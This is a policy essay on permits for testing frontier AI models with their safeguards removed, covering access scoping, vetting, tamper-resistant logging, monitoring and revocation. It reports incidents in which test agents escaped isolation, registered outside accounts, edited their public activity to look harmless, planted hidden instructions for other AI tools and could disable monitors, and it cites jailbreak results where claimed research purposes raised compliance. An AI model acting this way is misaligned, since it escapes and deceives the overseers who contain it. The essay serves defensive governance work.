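OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains the closest thing to an end-of-training trigger already in use. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes version 2 of the framework, from April 2025. A model that reaches the High level needs robust safeguards before deployment and security controls during development. A model that reaches the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity in September 2026.

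Depending on what the model can do, this rule can apply even before training ends, and it requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The passages that set the rule contain no exception for research. An exception may not be necessary, because OpenAI could argue that a helpful-only model on isolated machines, with a few vetted users, meets the standard. OpenAI seems to accept some testing of this kind, since UK AISI tested a pre-release Astra with the cyber classifiers off. However, that version kept its refusal training, and the tests may have begun before OpenAI settled on the Critical rating.

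Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also required the company to strengthen its deployment safeguards and security when a model crossed a capability threshold. Version 3.0, which replaced it in February 2026, judges risk by how much a model adds to what people can already do with public tools, according to Delaney and colleagues. Under that approach, a helpful-only version of an old model might need little protection, while a helpful-only version of a new one could need a great deal.

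Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) defines its critical levels as those at which a model may pose heightened risk "absent mitigation measures". It also describes safeguards for high-stakes internal deployments, where a model might undermine human control. As with Anthropic's policy, the core definitions quoted in the survey include no explicit exception for research.

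Some frameworks can count refusals as evidence of low capability. Under Microsoft's framework, a model is low risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it "does not respond to queries" about such attacks, or gives only public information. A highly capable model that has been trained well to refuse could meet that description. Seven of the twelve companies surveyed, including Microsoft, also intend to draw out a model's full abilities in testing. This should prevent testers from mistaking refusal for inability if they do it when assigning the same risk rating.

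SB 53 makes the wording of company frameworks more important, because a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes and may not make materially misleading statements about its compliance. If the framework requires safeguards during development and has no explicit research exception, the company must rely on its own interpretation of the framework each time it runs a helpful-only model. It can change the framework, but must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

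### Would an end-of-training rule conflict with the Code?

A rule that required every safeguard to be in place from the end of training, with no research exemption, would not contradict the wording of the Code's access clause. The Code calls for access to a helpful-only version only if one exists. If the law forbade such versions, the version with the fewest mitigations would be the one with every safeguard, and a developer could comply with the wording of Appendix 3.4 by giving evaluators that version.

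A developer that could not remove its own safeguards would find it much harder to comply with the rest of Appendix 3. Testers have to match the methods of relevant attackers, and assess safeguards under fine-tuning attacks and after attackers have switched them off. The developer could not properly test for an attacker who had stolen the weights. It would also struggle to write the part of the Model Report that compares the protected model with the fully elicited one.

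Because the Code is voluntary, a binding law that conflicted with it would take priority. The AI Act would still require a signatory that could not comply with both to show the Commission another way of assessing the same risks. For a model that refuses most dangerous questions, the alternatives would give weaker evidence.

A rule that covered only safeguards around the model would not cause this conflict, because under the Code developers must already secure unreleased weights and are expected to protect the model when evaluators get deeper access.

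## How could a research exemption be scoped?

An exemption from an end-of-training rule could be a permit with conditions that the AI Act's research exclusions lack. Every safeguard would stay on by default. A permit would let named people use one version of a model without specified safeguards, for a limited time and purpose. It would also state where they may work, which tools the model may have, how much they may use the model and what they may take away.

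Several of these terms, including temporary accounts and on-site review rooms, come from Charnock and colleagues, who borrow them from other industries. The EU's Code of Practice gives a normal length for an evaluation. The remaining terms, and the rule below for deciding which safeguards to lift, are inferences from how the tests work and from what went wrong in 2026.

### Lift only the safeguard that would spoil the measurement

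A permit should lift a safeguard only if the safeguard would spoil the measurement and no milder change would solve the problem. The reviewer applies this test to each safeguard separately. Refusals can hide how much information about pathogens a model can provide, so a capability test may need a version without them. An identity check doesn't change the model's answers, so the permit should leave it in place.

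A team can often calculate whether refusals affect a test result enough to require a helpful-only version of the model. In an invented example, a developer has promised stronger protections for any model that can solve half of a 300-task biology test. The finished model solves 105 tasks and refuses 15. Without refusals, its score would be between 35%, if it could solve none of the refused tasks, and 40%, if it could solve them all. Sampling error adds five or six points either way, which still leaves the model below the 50% threshold, so the team does not need a helpful-only version. If the model had solved 105 tasks but refused 90, the range would be 35% to 65%, and the team could not tell whether the model met the threshold.

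If a model solves *s* of *n* tasks and refuses *r*, there is a good case for removing the refusals when the threshold lies between *s*/*n* and (*s* + *r*)/*n*, or close enough to that range for sampling error to matter. OpenAI's researchers made a similar choice when they tested the ordinary o3 on cybersecurity, where it seldom refused. The calculation misses vague answers and deliberate underperformance, because neither counts as a refusal. A reviewer should therefore read a sample of the failed answers before rejecting an application.

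### Three requests

A team measuring how well a new model can plan laboratory work with dangerous pathogens would need a helpful-only version, because the finished model refuses too often to give a clear result. The biology classifiers would block many of that version's answers, so the developer would also have to stop them from blocking. The exemption needn't lift cybersecurity classifiers, account checks or monitoring, because these don't affect the model's biology answers.

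Keeping the model off the internet is harder to judge, because isolation can lower a score too. In OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss, part of the improvement in biology came from better use of the web, which a real attacker would also have. Putting a read-only copy of the scientific literature on the isolated network would loosen the isolation less than a live connection. The team can estimate how much isolation lowers scores by giving the ordinary model harmless biology tasks twice, once with the stored copy and once with live web access.

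Testing a classifier may not require an exemption. Testers need a helpful-only model only if the classifier checks outputs, and even then the classifier can stay on in record-only mode. If testers need only a fixed set of answers, one small team can generate them under a permit, and the others can use the stored set. Testers who develop new attacks still have to use the model, because they adapt each attempt to the last result.

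Interpretability studies vary even more in the access they need. Reading the finished model's activations does not require lifting any safeguard. A researcher who wants to know what safety training changed also needs a version from before that training, but she may not need its answers. The developer could let her run harmful prompts through the early version and collect the activations with text generation disabled. She might decode a few words from them, but she could not question the model about weapons. If she wants to know how the early version behaves, as in the tests of whether o3 falsified a log, the permit has to give her its outputs.

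### A stated purpose limits use but proves little

An application should name the decision that the result will inform, narrowly enough for a reviewer to tell whether a given query fits the stated purpose. For example, "whether this snapshot solves at least half of these 300 tasks" is a better statement of purpose than "biosecurity research", which covers almost any query about a pathogen. A narrow purpose helps a reviewer check later use, but it is poor evidence that the applicant is honest.

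AI models put too much weight on stated purposes. In October 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, published a test of models using 627 requests that a terrorist planning an attack might make. The National reports that models gave a usable answer in just under 2% of cases when the user claimed to be a terrorist who intended an atrocity, and in 16.9% when the user claimed to be a safety researcher. Adam Hadley, the group's founder, said that a model like this has not become safe but "has been made polite". According to LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'*, 24 models gave a complete answer even to a user who said plainly that he was a terrorist.

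Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* announced an earlier edition of the test in July, which covered 27 models and which Hadley describes in CTC at West Point's *Guardrails Under Test*. Models complied with 17% of requests when the stated reason was harm and 42% when it was research, with nothing else changed. The effect was substantial in both editions, but they covered different sets of models, so the larger ratio in October does not show that the problem is growing.

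According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, the benchmark measures what information a model gives out, but not whether anyone could use it. It also doesn't test the people who approve access, who can ask for references and check an applicant's employer. But a reviewer who relies only on the stated purpose has no better evidence than the models were given.

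Suppose, again with invented figures, that one applicant in 100 is malicious. Anyone can claim to be a researcher, and if malicious applicants do so as readily as honest ones, the malicious share of those making the claim is still one in 100. If applicants must also pass a background check that 95% of honest applicants pass but only 10% of malicious ones do, about one in 940 of those who pass is malicious. The check helps because it is harder for malicious applicants to pass than for honest ones.

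Stating a purpose also does little to help honest researchers get answers. In the October test, models gave no usable answer to about 83% of the requests from self-described safety researchers. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told CBS News that when his company investigated the July attack on its servers, advanced closed models refused to help because they misclassified the work as an attempted exploit. The company used Chinese open-weight models instead.

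Once a developer removes a model's refusals, the model hardly filters requests, so someone has to check users before they get access. ČT24's *Mnohým AI chybí dostatečná opatření při dotazech vztažených k terorismu, varuje zpráva* (2026) reports that 13 models with altered safeguards answered between 87% and 92% of terrorism-related questions, on average. The National reports that Tech Against Terrorism recommends requiring verified identity for access to copies without safeguards that fail an independent test. Jernite objects that some of the group's recommendations are incompatible with open research. This objection is serious for models that anyone can download, but much less so when a developer controls who can use a model on its own servers.

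### How other dangerous research vets people

US law on select agents, which are pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten health or agriculture, offers a strict model for vetting. Under the federal regulation *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments* (eCFR), a laboratory may not give anyone access until the Attorney General has carried out a security risk assessment and the health secretary, or the head of the federal animal and plant health agency, has approved that person. Even people who work for a respected laboratory need this individual approval.

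The 2005 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations also required suitable education, training or experience. It counted people as having access to an agent if they could gain possession of it, even if they did not have it. The same definition applied to AI would include an administrator who can copy a helpful-only model's weights but never prompts the model. A list of permitted users that left out this administrator would omit one of the people best able to steal the model.

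A laboratory that works with select agents must also register and have a vetted Responsible Official who is accountable for it. According to the eCFR, a laboratory that loses this official must tell the government immediately and may continue its work only if it appoints another approved person. Registration lasts at most three years. AI evaluators could register in the same way, with one person at each institution responsible for its list of vetted staff.

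The rules for research on Schedule I drugs, the most tightly controlled class in the United States, are a closer model for the permit itself. eCFR's *Research protocols* requires applicants to give their name, affiliation and qualifications, including a list of publications. They must also give the purpose, the substance and amount needed, the duration, the location, and the security measures to prevent diversion to other uses, according to the copy of the rule on the legal website FindLaw. Most of these have a counterpart in AI research. The substance corresponds to the model version, the amount to the number of queries, and diversion to a leak of weights or dangerous answers.

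A researcher who wants to change an approved study of a Schedule I drug has to submit a supplemental protocol. FindLaw's *Action on applications for research in Schedule I substances* says that officials process it in the same way as an original application. An AI permit could require the same process when a researcher switches to a newer model snapshot or adds fine-tuning.

These regimes are useful guides to vetting and registration, but much poorer guides to controlling what people learn from a model once the work begins. A laboratory can track a material by weighing what remains in a vial, but a developer has no equivalent way to tell whether an evaluator has memorised an answer.

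### Limits on the model, the room and the results

A permit should identify the exact model snapshot, so that a team cannot move on to a stronger model. It should also say which subjects the team may explore. A helpful-only model has no refusals on any subject, so a team with permission to study biology could also ask it to write malware. The developer cannot easily restore the refusals for one subject, but it can leave the cybersecurity classifiers blocking while the biology classifiers only record what they flag. A question about a toxin may set off both the biology and the chemistry classifiers, so a biology team may have some relevant questions blocked. The team should count these blocks and apply for a change to the permit if they affect the result.

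Charnock and colleagues point to on-site review rooms, escorts, personnel screening and a ban on wireless connections for devices the developer does not own. On-site work suits evaluators who can show the developer their questions. A government institute may not be free to show classified questions, so it could instead work in its own secure room and reach the model through a controlled interface, with the weights still on the developer's servers.

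The incidents of 2026 suggest two further precautions. At Irregular, the companies believed the test machines were offline, so someone should try to reach the internet from them before the first query. At OpenAI, agents got out through a service for fetching software packages. A team should therefore install its software beforehand and remove any such service from the network.

Charnock and colleagues also recommend least privilege, under which evaluators get only the information they need for their role. The same principle can limit the model's tools. A biology test may require a calculator and software for analysing genetic sequences, but is unlikely to require email or a way to order DNA.

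Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that disable themselves and servers that cut off access after an agreed period, which would enforce the time limit automatically. They also warn that evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. The exemption could therefore require applicants to declare which other developers they work for.

Developers have a conflict of interest over what evaluators may disclose. Full transcripts may contain a working jailbreak or instructions for handling a pathogen. Charnock and colleagues suggest redacting sensitive details that are not central to the results, sharing high-risk reports only with evaluators who have strong security, and using non-disclosure agreements. But a company can also use such an agreement to hide an embarrassing result. The permit should therefore define confidential material by type,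 such as hazardous content and weaknesses that the developer has not yet fixed, and leave evaluators free to publish their scores and their criticism of the company.

### A worked permit

The permit below is invented. It continues the example of the 300-task biology test, in the version where the finished model solved 105 tasks and refused 90.

| Term | What the permit allows | Where the term comes from |
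|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Finding out whether the model can solve at least half of the 300 tasks | Drug-research protocols for the statement of purpose; the link to one decision is an inference |
| People | Six named people: three biologists, an engineer, a statistician and a security officer | Select-agent rules for individual vetting; Charnock and colleagues for separate duties |
| Model version | One helpful-only snapshot, through prompts and outputs only | EU Code of Practice for helpful-only access; the limit to one snapshot is an inference |
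| Safeguards lifted | Refusal training, and blocking by the biology classifiers; all other classifiers keep blocking | Inference from the test of necessity |
| Place and network | A room at the developer's offices, company devices, and a network with no internet connection | Charnock and colleagues for on-site work; the full isolation is an inference from the 2026 incidents |
| Tools | Calculator, sequence-analysis software, read-only scientific library | Least privilege, extended from people to the model |
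| Duration | 20 business days, after which the accounts disable themselves | EU Code of Practice; Charnock and colleagues |
| Volume | 5,000 queries, of which at most 500 are free-form | Inference |
| What may leave | Scores, methods and conclusions; transcripts stay in the room | Charnock and colleagues for redaction; the right to publish conclusions follows existing agreements with some evaluators |

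Four of the six people can query the model. The biologists write prompts and read answers, and the engineer looks after the server and runs the automated tests. The statistician sees scores but no answers, and the security officer, who clears whatever leaves the room, has no account on the model.

The cap on queries comes from the design of the test. Five attempts at each of the 300 tasks take 1,500 queries, and another 1,500 are reserved for a full repeat in case a run fails. The team has 1,000 queries for developing prompts and 500 for harmless biology tasks, which it also gives to the ordinary model to check whether the helpful-only training damaged the model. The last 500 are for the biologists' own follow-up questions.

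With 300 tasks and a score near 50%, the margin of error is about six points, so a score of 60% would be conclusive but 52% would not. Raising the cap to allow more attempts at the same tasks would not help much, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. A team that needed a more precise answer would have to write more tasks.

An overall cap does little to stop a malicious biologist, who might need only a few dozen answers. It protects better against bulk copying, such as collecting the model's answers to train another model. The separate limit on free-form queries is more useful against misuse, because the three team members together average only 25 a day, few enough for someone to read them all. For the other 4,500 queries, the team has to submit its tasks before it starts, so a reviewer can check whether a prompt belongs to a submitted task.

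Capping the number of queries is a poor way to limit a test of an AI agent, because an agent can take thousands of steps after one instruction. In UK AISI's July tests, one Mythos 5 agent pursued the same real-world target for about 34 hours. A permit for that kind of test should limit running time and computing power instead.

### Who approves?

Charnock and colleagues leave open who should approve access. The research team's managers understand the experiment best and could approve a request the same day. But they also want the result, and perhaps the product launch that depends on it. They might approve an unnecessary request because it makes their team's work easier, or reject a necessary one because the research could produce bad news.

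A separate board inside the company would reduce this conflict if its members came from security and from scientific teams with no part in the project. It could decide within days, and confidential details would not leave the company. But it would still answer to the same chief executive and might give way when a launch was near.

A regulator has no stake in the launch and can check records that a company cannot see, but it would need scientific advice. For research on Schedule I drugs, the US Food and Drug Administration advises on the applicant's competence and the merits of the protocol, and the Drug Enforcement Administration then makes the decision. An AI regulator could similarly make decisions with advice from a technical body such as CAISI.

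The main difficulty with a regulator is time. The FDA has 21 days to review a nonclinical protocol before it makes a recommendation. If an AI regulator took as long, the review and 20 business days of testing would take seven weeks. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview six weeks after its staff began using an early version, so a team that applied on the first day would still have been testing when the model was announced.

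The best arrangement is probably for a regulator to vet people and institutions in advance and for a company board to approve each project. Vetting does not depend on any particular model, so it can take months without delaying a test. Doing it in advance also gives a team time to replace members who fail. If each honest applicant has a 95% chance of passing, as in the earlier example, a team of six has about a 26% chance of losing at least one member. The board would send the regulator a copy of every permit, and the regulator could suspend any of them.

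Who approves a permit could also depend on its risk. The regulator might decide on the few riskiest permits, such as those that let a team fine-tune a frontier model without limits or move its weights to other machines. Managers could approve a test in which classifiers stop blocking but the model keeps its refusals and the network stays isolated.

Permits should become easier to get as a model ages. CBS News reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 repositories advertising uncensored models in late September, and that some models stripped of their safeguards are only months behind the frontier. If a helpful-only version is no more capable than the best of these, a lengthy approval process would delay research and do very little for safety. The comparison has to be with the strongest stripped model in the relevant subject, since many of them may be small or badly damaged.

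### If everything counts as research

Almost any internal use of a model at an AI company can be described as research. Staff use models to write code for experiments, generate training data and evaluate other models. A broad research exemption would let a company use helpful-only models for all of this work. The rule would then achieve very little, because safeguards against misuse by employees would begin only at release.

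The necessity test addresses most of this objection because it ties the exemption to a particular measurement. An engineer who wants help with training code does not need a model that will explain how to grow a pathogen. If the ordinary model mistakenly refuses some of her work, the company should fix those refusals rather than give her a model that never refuses.

Two existing uses are harder to classify because the helpful-only model was a tool for studying another model. A helpful-only Claude wrote the conversations for *AuditBench*, and Anthropic has used a helpful-only model to play the user in its behavioural audits. The exemption should cover such tools, but only where an ordinary model's refusals would leave gaps in the material. An auditing program that the developer uses on every new model would need a longer, renewable permit. In return, the developer could give only that program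 access to the helpful-only model, so that no employee could question it directly.

A company could still give itself hundreds of individually defensible permits. One remedy is to publish the number of permits in force and the number of people they cover. Delaney and colleagues would keep details of employee access confidential, but totals would be much less useful to a malicious insider. If most of a company's researchers held permits for helpful-only models, a regulator would have good reason to reconsider how the board was applying the test.

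### If the company chooses its examiners

A narrow exemption creates the opposite problem, because a company that controls the permits can keep out its critics or admit them on terms too tight for them to find anything. It can cite safety for each refusal, and outsiders may be unable to show that this is an excuse. Companies already have much of this power. Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for the staff it sends, and Anthropic reportedly declined to submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI before launch. A formal permit could make similar decisions look more legitimate than they are.

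The loss would be considerable, because an outside test is worth much more when the tester is independent. Charnock and colleagues note that outside reviewers have no clear conflict of interest. If reviewers keep access to the same model, they can also repeat a company's tests, which makes it harder for the company to publish only its best runs.

These two objections are partly compatible, since a permit can be strict about what people do and still be open to a wide range of applicants. If a public body has vetted an evaluator, the company can no longer refuse her as untrustworthy. It should have to explain in writing which term her application fails to meet, and she should be able to appeal to the regulator. The same terms should apply to staff and outsiders. If a company lets employees query a helpful-only model from their desks, it would have little basis for claiming that a vetted biologist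 in a locked room is too great a risk.

Lack of capacity is a better reason for turning someone away. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that safeguards for outside access take staff time, and that companies may not have people with the right experience. They suggest a dedicated liaison and common standards so that companies and evaluators spend less time negotiating. A company still cannot host everyone, so whoever decides which evaluators go first largely decides who examines the model. The regulator could fill some places itself, for instance by reserving one in each round of tests for an evaluator the company did not select.

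Registration would also favour established institutes over graduate students, who usually can't pay for a vetted official or wait months for clearance. A university with a registered official could sponsor a student, though she would still have to pass the background check. Nationality may also be an obstacle, because an American register might exclude UK AISI's staff unless the two governments agreed to accept each other's vetting.

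## How could use under an exemption be logged, watched and stopped?

The permit for the 300-task biology test allows only six people to use one model, for one purpose, for 20 business days. But once a developer has removed a model's refusals, the model will answer questions outside the permit as readily as those within it. The developer or a regulator therefore needs a record of what people asked and, for some tests, a way to interrupt their work.

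### What to record

Charnock and colleagues suggest audit trails that show who connected to a server and what they did there, such as which files they opened. Use of a helpful-only model needs a fuller record, because a reviewer who sees only that a biologist was connected for three hours can't tell whether the biologist ran the planned test or asked private questions about a toxin.

*AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary in the security publication SC Media, argues that every evaluation should leave a "receipt". If a testing firm discovers months later that it set up an environment wrongly, the receipts should let it tell each customer whether the fault affected their runs.

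| Entry | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Person and permit number | Whether this person had permission on that day |
| Exact model snapshot | Whether the team moved on to a stronger model |
| State of each safeguard | Whether a classifier was off, only recording, or blocking |
| Prompts and outputs | Whether the questions fitted the purpose, and which dangerous answers someone has seen |
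| Tool calls, including rejected ones | What an agent tried to do as well as what it did |
| Network traffic | Whether anything left the test environment, and where it went |
| Configuration of the test | Which other runs share a fault |

Rejected tool calls are easy to leave out of a log because nothing came of them. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance published on 16 October by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, lists them as evidence to preserve, according to the summary in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The guidance also calls for time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs that agents cannot reach. In UK AISI's July tests, an agent edited its earlier activity on the code-hosting site GitHub to look harmless after someone challenged it in public. An agent with access to its own log could edit that in the same way.

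One standard protection is a hash chain. A hash function *H* turns any text into a short fingerprint, and it is practically impossible to find a second text with the same fingerprint. If *e*ᵢ is the *i*th entry in the log, the keeper also stores

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *H*(*e*ᵢ)).

Changing an early entry changes every later value of *h*. If the keeper sends the latest value to an outsider each evening, the outsider can tell if the keeper rewrites earlier days. The chain does not detect events that were never logged.

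### How long to keep it

Anthropic found the last of its four incidents at Irregular seven months after it happened. A company that kept its logs for only 30 days, the minimum in the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire, would no longer have had the logs from that incident. Under the European Commission's Code of Practice, developers keep documentation for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. The documentation includes a detailed description of the evaluations and their results, but the retention rule does not mention raw prompts and answers.

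Keeping every answer for ten years would be dangerous. In the biology test, the log would hold the model's attempts at 300 hazardous tasks, and if it also held the grades, a thief would know which attempts were right. The thief wouldn't need the model or the hardware to run it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) rates accidental exposure as a high risk for evaluation data and results. The study, which Google supported, drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. It recommends policies for storing and moving transcripts, and contracts that require evaluators to destroy data.

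A reasonable compromise would be to keep the prompts and answers for one year, encrypted and stored separately from the grades, and everything else for ten years. One year would have covered the longest delay in the 2026 cases with some margin. The hash chain would still work after the deletion, because each link needs only an entry's fingerprint, not its text. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile the new guidance with their privacy and data-minimisation duties before an incident, because after one they may have to stop deleting anything relevant.

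Logs can also contain attacks on whoever reads them. Under the US guidance, operators should treat a model's outputs as possible attacks on the monitors. This worry is realistic because one of the agents in the July tests planted hidden instructions for other AI tools. An AI model that scans transcripts should therefore have no tools and no power to close an alert.

### Watching a run as it happens

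Reading logs the next day can show what went wrong, but by then it is too late to prevent it. In July, AISI had only general security monitoring and took three days to notice its agents' attacks. Staff then ended every run within an hour. Reading the logs daily would probably have shortened the 34-hour campaign against the open-source project, but the agents would already have sent some of the messages to real people.

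Monitoring a hacking test is difficult because the permitted work looks like an attack. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by the testing firm Irregular, reports that existing monitors and most classifiers flag most of a model's legitimate actions. The firm's real incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns.

Suppose one run in 10,000 involves a real incident, and a monitor catches every incident but wrongly flags 1% of normal runs. Over 10,000 runs, it would raise about 100 false alarms and one real one. A person spending 20 minutes on each alarm would need about 34 hours to check them all. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of evaluations.

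It is much easier to monitor where an agent's traffic goes. An attack on a simulated server may use the same commands as an attack on a real one, but it goes to a different address. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a strict list of permitted destinations where possible, with a monitored gateway for any traffic that has to leave. The gateway can block traffic to an unlisted address without anyone judging what the agent intended.

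Agents can escape through an approved destination, as they did at OpenAI through the service for fetching software. The agencies tell operators to expect agents to find such weaknesses frequently. They also suggest canaries, decoys that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch. For example, if an agent uses a fake password stored outside its permitted area, the boundary has failed. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that operators should have a shutdown policy for when a monitor breaks or someone tampers with it. The safest policy is to stop the run, since otherwise an agent could disable its monitor and continue unwatched.

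In a question-and-answer test, the server would have to hold back suspicious answers, because the harm may be complete once a dangerous answer is on the screen. In the biology test, the team could register the fingerprints of its fixed prompts in advance, and the server could hold the answer to any prompt that did not match. Prompts under development and free-form questions would not match, so a person would have to read each one before releasing the answer. Evaluators may object if that person works for the developer.

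### The evaluators' right to privacy

Appendix 3.5 of the European Commission's Code bars signatories from undermining external evaluations "by storing and/or analysing inputs and/or outputs from test runs" without the evaluators' express permission. This is sensible because a developer that reads the test questions could train its next model on them, fix only the weaknesses it saw the evaluators probe, or prepare a rebuttal before they have finished. But if the developer can't see any of the questions, it has no direct way to notice an evaluator using a helpful-only model to plan an attack.

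The clause protects only external evaluators, so a developer can log everything its own staff do. It mentions inputs and outputs but not account names, connection times or the number of queries, so a developer can probably record those without permission. Evaluators can also consent to more logging. But if a developer makes consent a condition of access, the requirement for "express permission" gives evaluators little protection.

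Recital 10 of the Code also recognises that companies cannot document serious incidents only in retrospect, because the relevant information may by then be lost or overwritten. The two provisions are compatible if someone keeps a full record and the developer reads it only with the evaluators' agreement.

The simplest arrangement is for the evaluator to keep the log. This complies with the Code and suits a government institute whose questions are classified. But if an evaluator misuses the model, that person or their employer holds the evidence, and a small institute may protect hazardous answers less well than a large company would. The developer can at least detect missing entries by comparing the log with its own count of queries. For example, if its servers handled 5,000 queries and the evaluator's log contains 4,980, the other 20 need to be explained.

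A sealed log would stay encrypted on the developer's servers. Opening it would require an alert and two keys, one held by the evaluator and one by an outsider. Relying on alerts is a weakness because a biologist who asks for more detail than the test requires, but stays on the permitted subject, may never trigger one, and then nobody would open the log. A developer that wants to see the results early may also be tempted to set a low threshold for alerts. Keeping even an encrypted copy arguably counts as "storing", so the developer should get the evaluators' permission before the test begins.

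An independent custodian could hold the logs and read them routinely. It could find misuse that the evaluator had missed or concealed, without showing the developer the questions. But a custodian that served several companies would accumulate dangerous answers from all of their models, and one break-in could expose them all. It would also need staff who understand virology or hacking well enough to recognise misuse, so more people would read the answers.

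Automated alerts without content would reveal the least, because the developer's classifiers would check each exchange as it happened and report only its subject and time. When evaluators test a model on biological weapons, nearly every exchange would set off the biology classifier, so these alerts would be useless for the permitted subject. They would work much better for other subjects, since a biology team has little reason to trigger a cybersecurity alert. The checking is still analysis and needs the evaluators' permission, though they may be more willing to grant it. Hurel and colleagues make the developer alone responsible for reviewing patterns in evaluators' queries. In Europe, a developer would need the same permission if that review included what the evaluators had typed.

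For an outside team, the best arrangement is probably for the evaluator to keep the full log and send the custodian a fingerprint of it each evening. The custodian would read a sample of the entries on the evaluator's premises, and the developer would see the number of queries and any alerts about subjects outside the permit. Misuse within the permitted subject would not trigger those alerts, so only the evaluator's own security officer, or the custodian when reading the sample, could catch it.

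When the developer's own staff use the model, the company can read everything, but it may prefer not to report what it finds. It could send the regulator everything in the log except the prompts, outputs and tool calls. That would be enough for the regulator to check the company's use against its permits.

### What has changed since July 2026

AISI now intends to grant agents internet access only when a team can justify it. It already had fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations and said it was adding them to its cyber ranges. It also announced an audit of past evaluations, checks that each task is solvable, and monitoring that can flag or block actions during a run.

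On 4 August, OpenAI promised to review its approach to outside testing in the coming weeks. The review would cover isolation, credential handling, monitoring, stop conditions, incident notification, and requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. OpenAI also said it would bring together national institutes, independent evaluators and other developers to improve shared practices.

Irregular is expanding manual review and creating an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It plans to document each test's set-up with its customers and to agree in advance how to share transcripts after an incident. It also wants to check before each run that the name of a fictional target does not match a real website, because new domains appear all the time.

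The clean-up is better documented than the measures to prevent a repeat. Irregular says it disabled the faulty evaluation, reviewed the relevant logs and made sure the affected parties were notified. Anthropic has searched its old test transcripts, and an independent report on UK AISI's tests has appeared. UK AISI's real-time monitoring and OpenAI's stop conditions were plans when the two organisations announced them in August, and the announcements are not evidence that the measures work. UK AISI's later tests of GPT-6 Astra used simulated targets, which fits a more cautious approach but does not show whether the new monitoring was running.

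Shared standards are also at an early stage. Hurel and colleagues reported in May that no international standard existed for giving third parties access to frontier models. The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA partly fills this gap in the United States. The Vanguard USA quotes CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, as saying the guidance is aimed particularly at unreleased agents "with reduced safeguards".

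The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise its operator's limits. Actions directed by the operator or an attacker do not count. A scientist who asks a helpful-only model for help with a weapon therefore does not cause a control incident, because the model followed its user's instructions. The agencies also treat the actions of an intentionally backdoored model as instructed, which may exclude some of the deliberately faulty models that alignment researchers build. A permit scheme would need its own definition of misuse by people.

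Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a draft Frontier Model Forum proposal that scores a jailbreak from zero to three on each of four measures, including how much capability it unlocks. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the system before then. The scores could help a developer decide how urgently to respond if a tester's jailbreak leaks, but they do not cover logging or containment. Irregular has promised a white paper on best practice for testing. In November, NIST published findings from a May workshop with more than 400 participants. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, the participants identified monitoring, evidence preservation, credential revocation and contract terms on incident notification as areas that need more work.

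### When access ends

Hurel and colleagues recommend credentials that expire automatically, a checklist for closing each project and a search for dormant accounts. The EU Code's check on who may access unreleased weights is a useful backstop, but it is required only every six months, so an account that someone forgot to close could stay open for almost half a year after a 20-day permit expires.

Revoking access early is harder when an agent has been working, because the agent may have created its own access. Closing the tester's account would not have closed the outside accounts that GPT-5.6 Sol registered in the July tests. ExecutiveGov reports a similar concern from the NIST workshop, that isolating one machine may not contain an agent with access to several connected services. Whoever revokes access can therefore also use the log of tool calls to find what else to shut down.

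The team should write its stopping rules before the first run, when nobody has a result to protect. A run might end at once if the agent contacts an address outside the permitted range, uses a password nobody gave it, or continues while the monitor is down. A milder sign, such as an alert about an unrelated subject, might pause the run until someone has checked it. Under the US guidance, operators also pause similar agents, which may have the same fault.

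In June, OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to stop a suspicious run. A rule could require suspicious runs to stop by default and allow only a senior person outside the project to restart them. A good test for restarting, included in National Law Review's summary of the guidance, is to replay the incident and check that the strengthened controls would have caught it.

Stopping a run also affects the measurement. If a monitor ends 15 of 300 tasks early and the team counts them as failures, the score could be up to five percentage points too low. The team should report the stopped tasks separately, as it would refusals.

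A developer could also revoke a permit to end an embarrassing study. It should be able to suspend access immediately, but it should have to give the evaluator and the regulator written reasons within a few days. The evaluator should remain free to publish any results obtained before the suspension.

### Telling others

OpenAI says it heard about UK AISI's incident on 3 August, six days after the institute discovered it. During that time, other testers might have been running the same model with the same safeguards off. A permit could require a short notice within 24 hours, even if the cause is still unknown, and a fuller report later. Testing firms with several customers should warn all of them.

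Hurel and colleagues also propose that evaluators tell the developer about a newly discovered dangerous capability within an agreed number of hours. This duty is separate from incident reporting because the test may have gone as planned. It gives the developer time to strengthen its protections before the finding leaks.

Near misses are worth reporting too. NIST, NSA and CISA define a near miss as an occurrence that fell short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. Companies may be reluctant to report events that harmed nobody, particularly if a regulator might suspend their permits. To encourage reporting, the regulator could treat a prompt report as evidence of good monitoring and suspend permits only when someone concealed an event.

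### What an auditor could check

An outside auditor could compare the list of permits with the accounts on the server and check that each account closed on time. She could recompute the hash chain and compare it with the values the custodian received. She could also order a shutdown without warning and time it, or ask a staff member to send a harmless question that breaks the permit's terms and see whether anyone notices.

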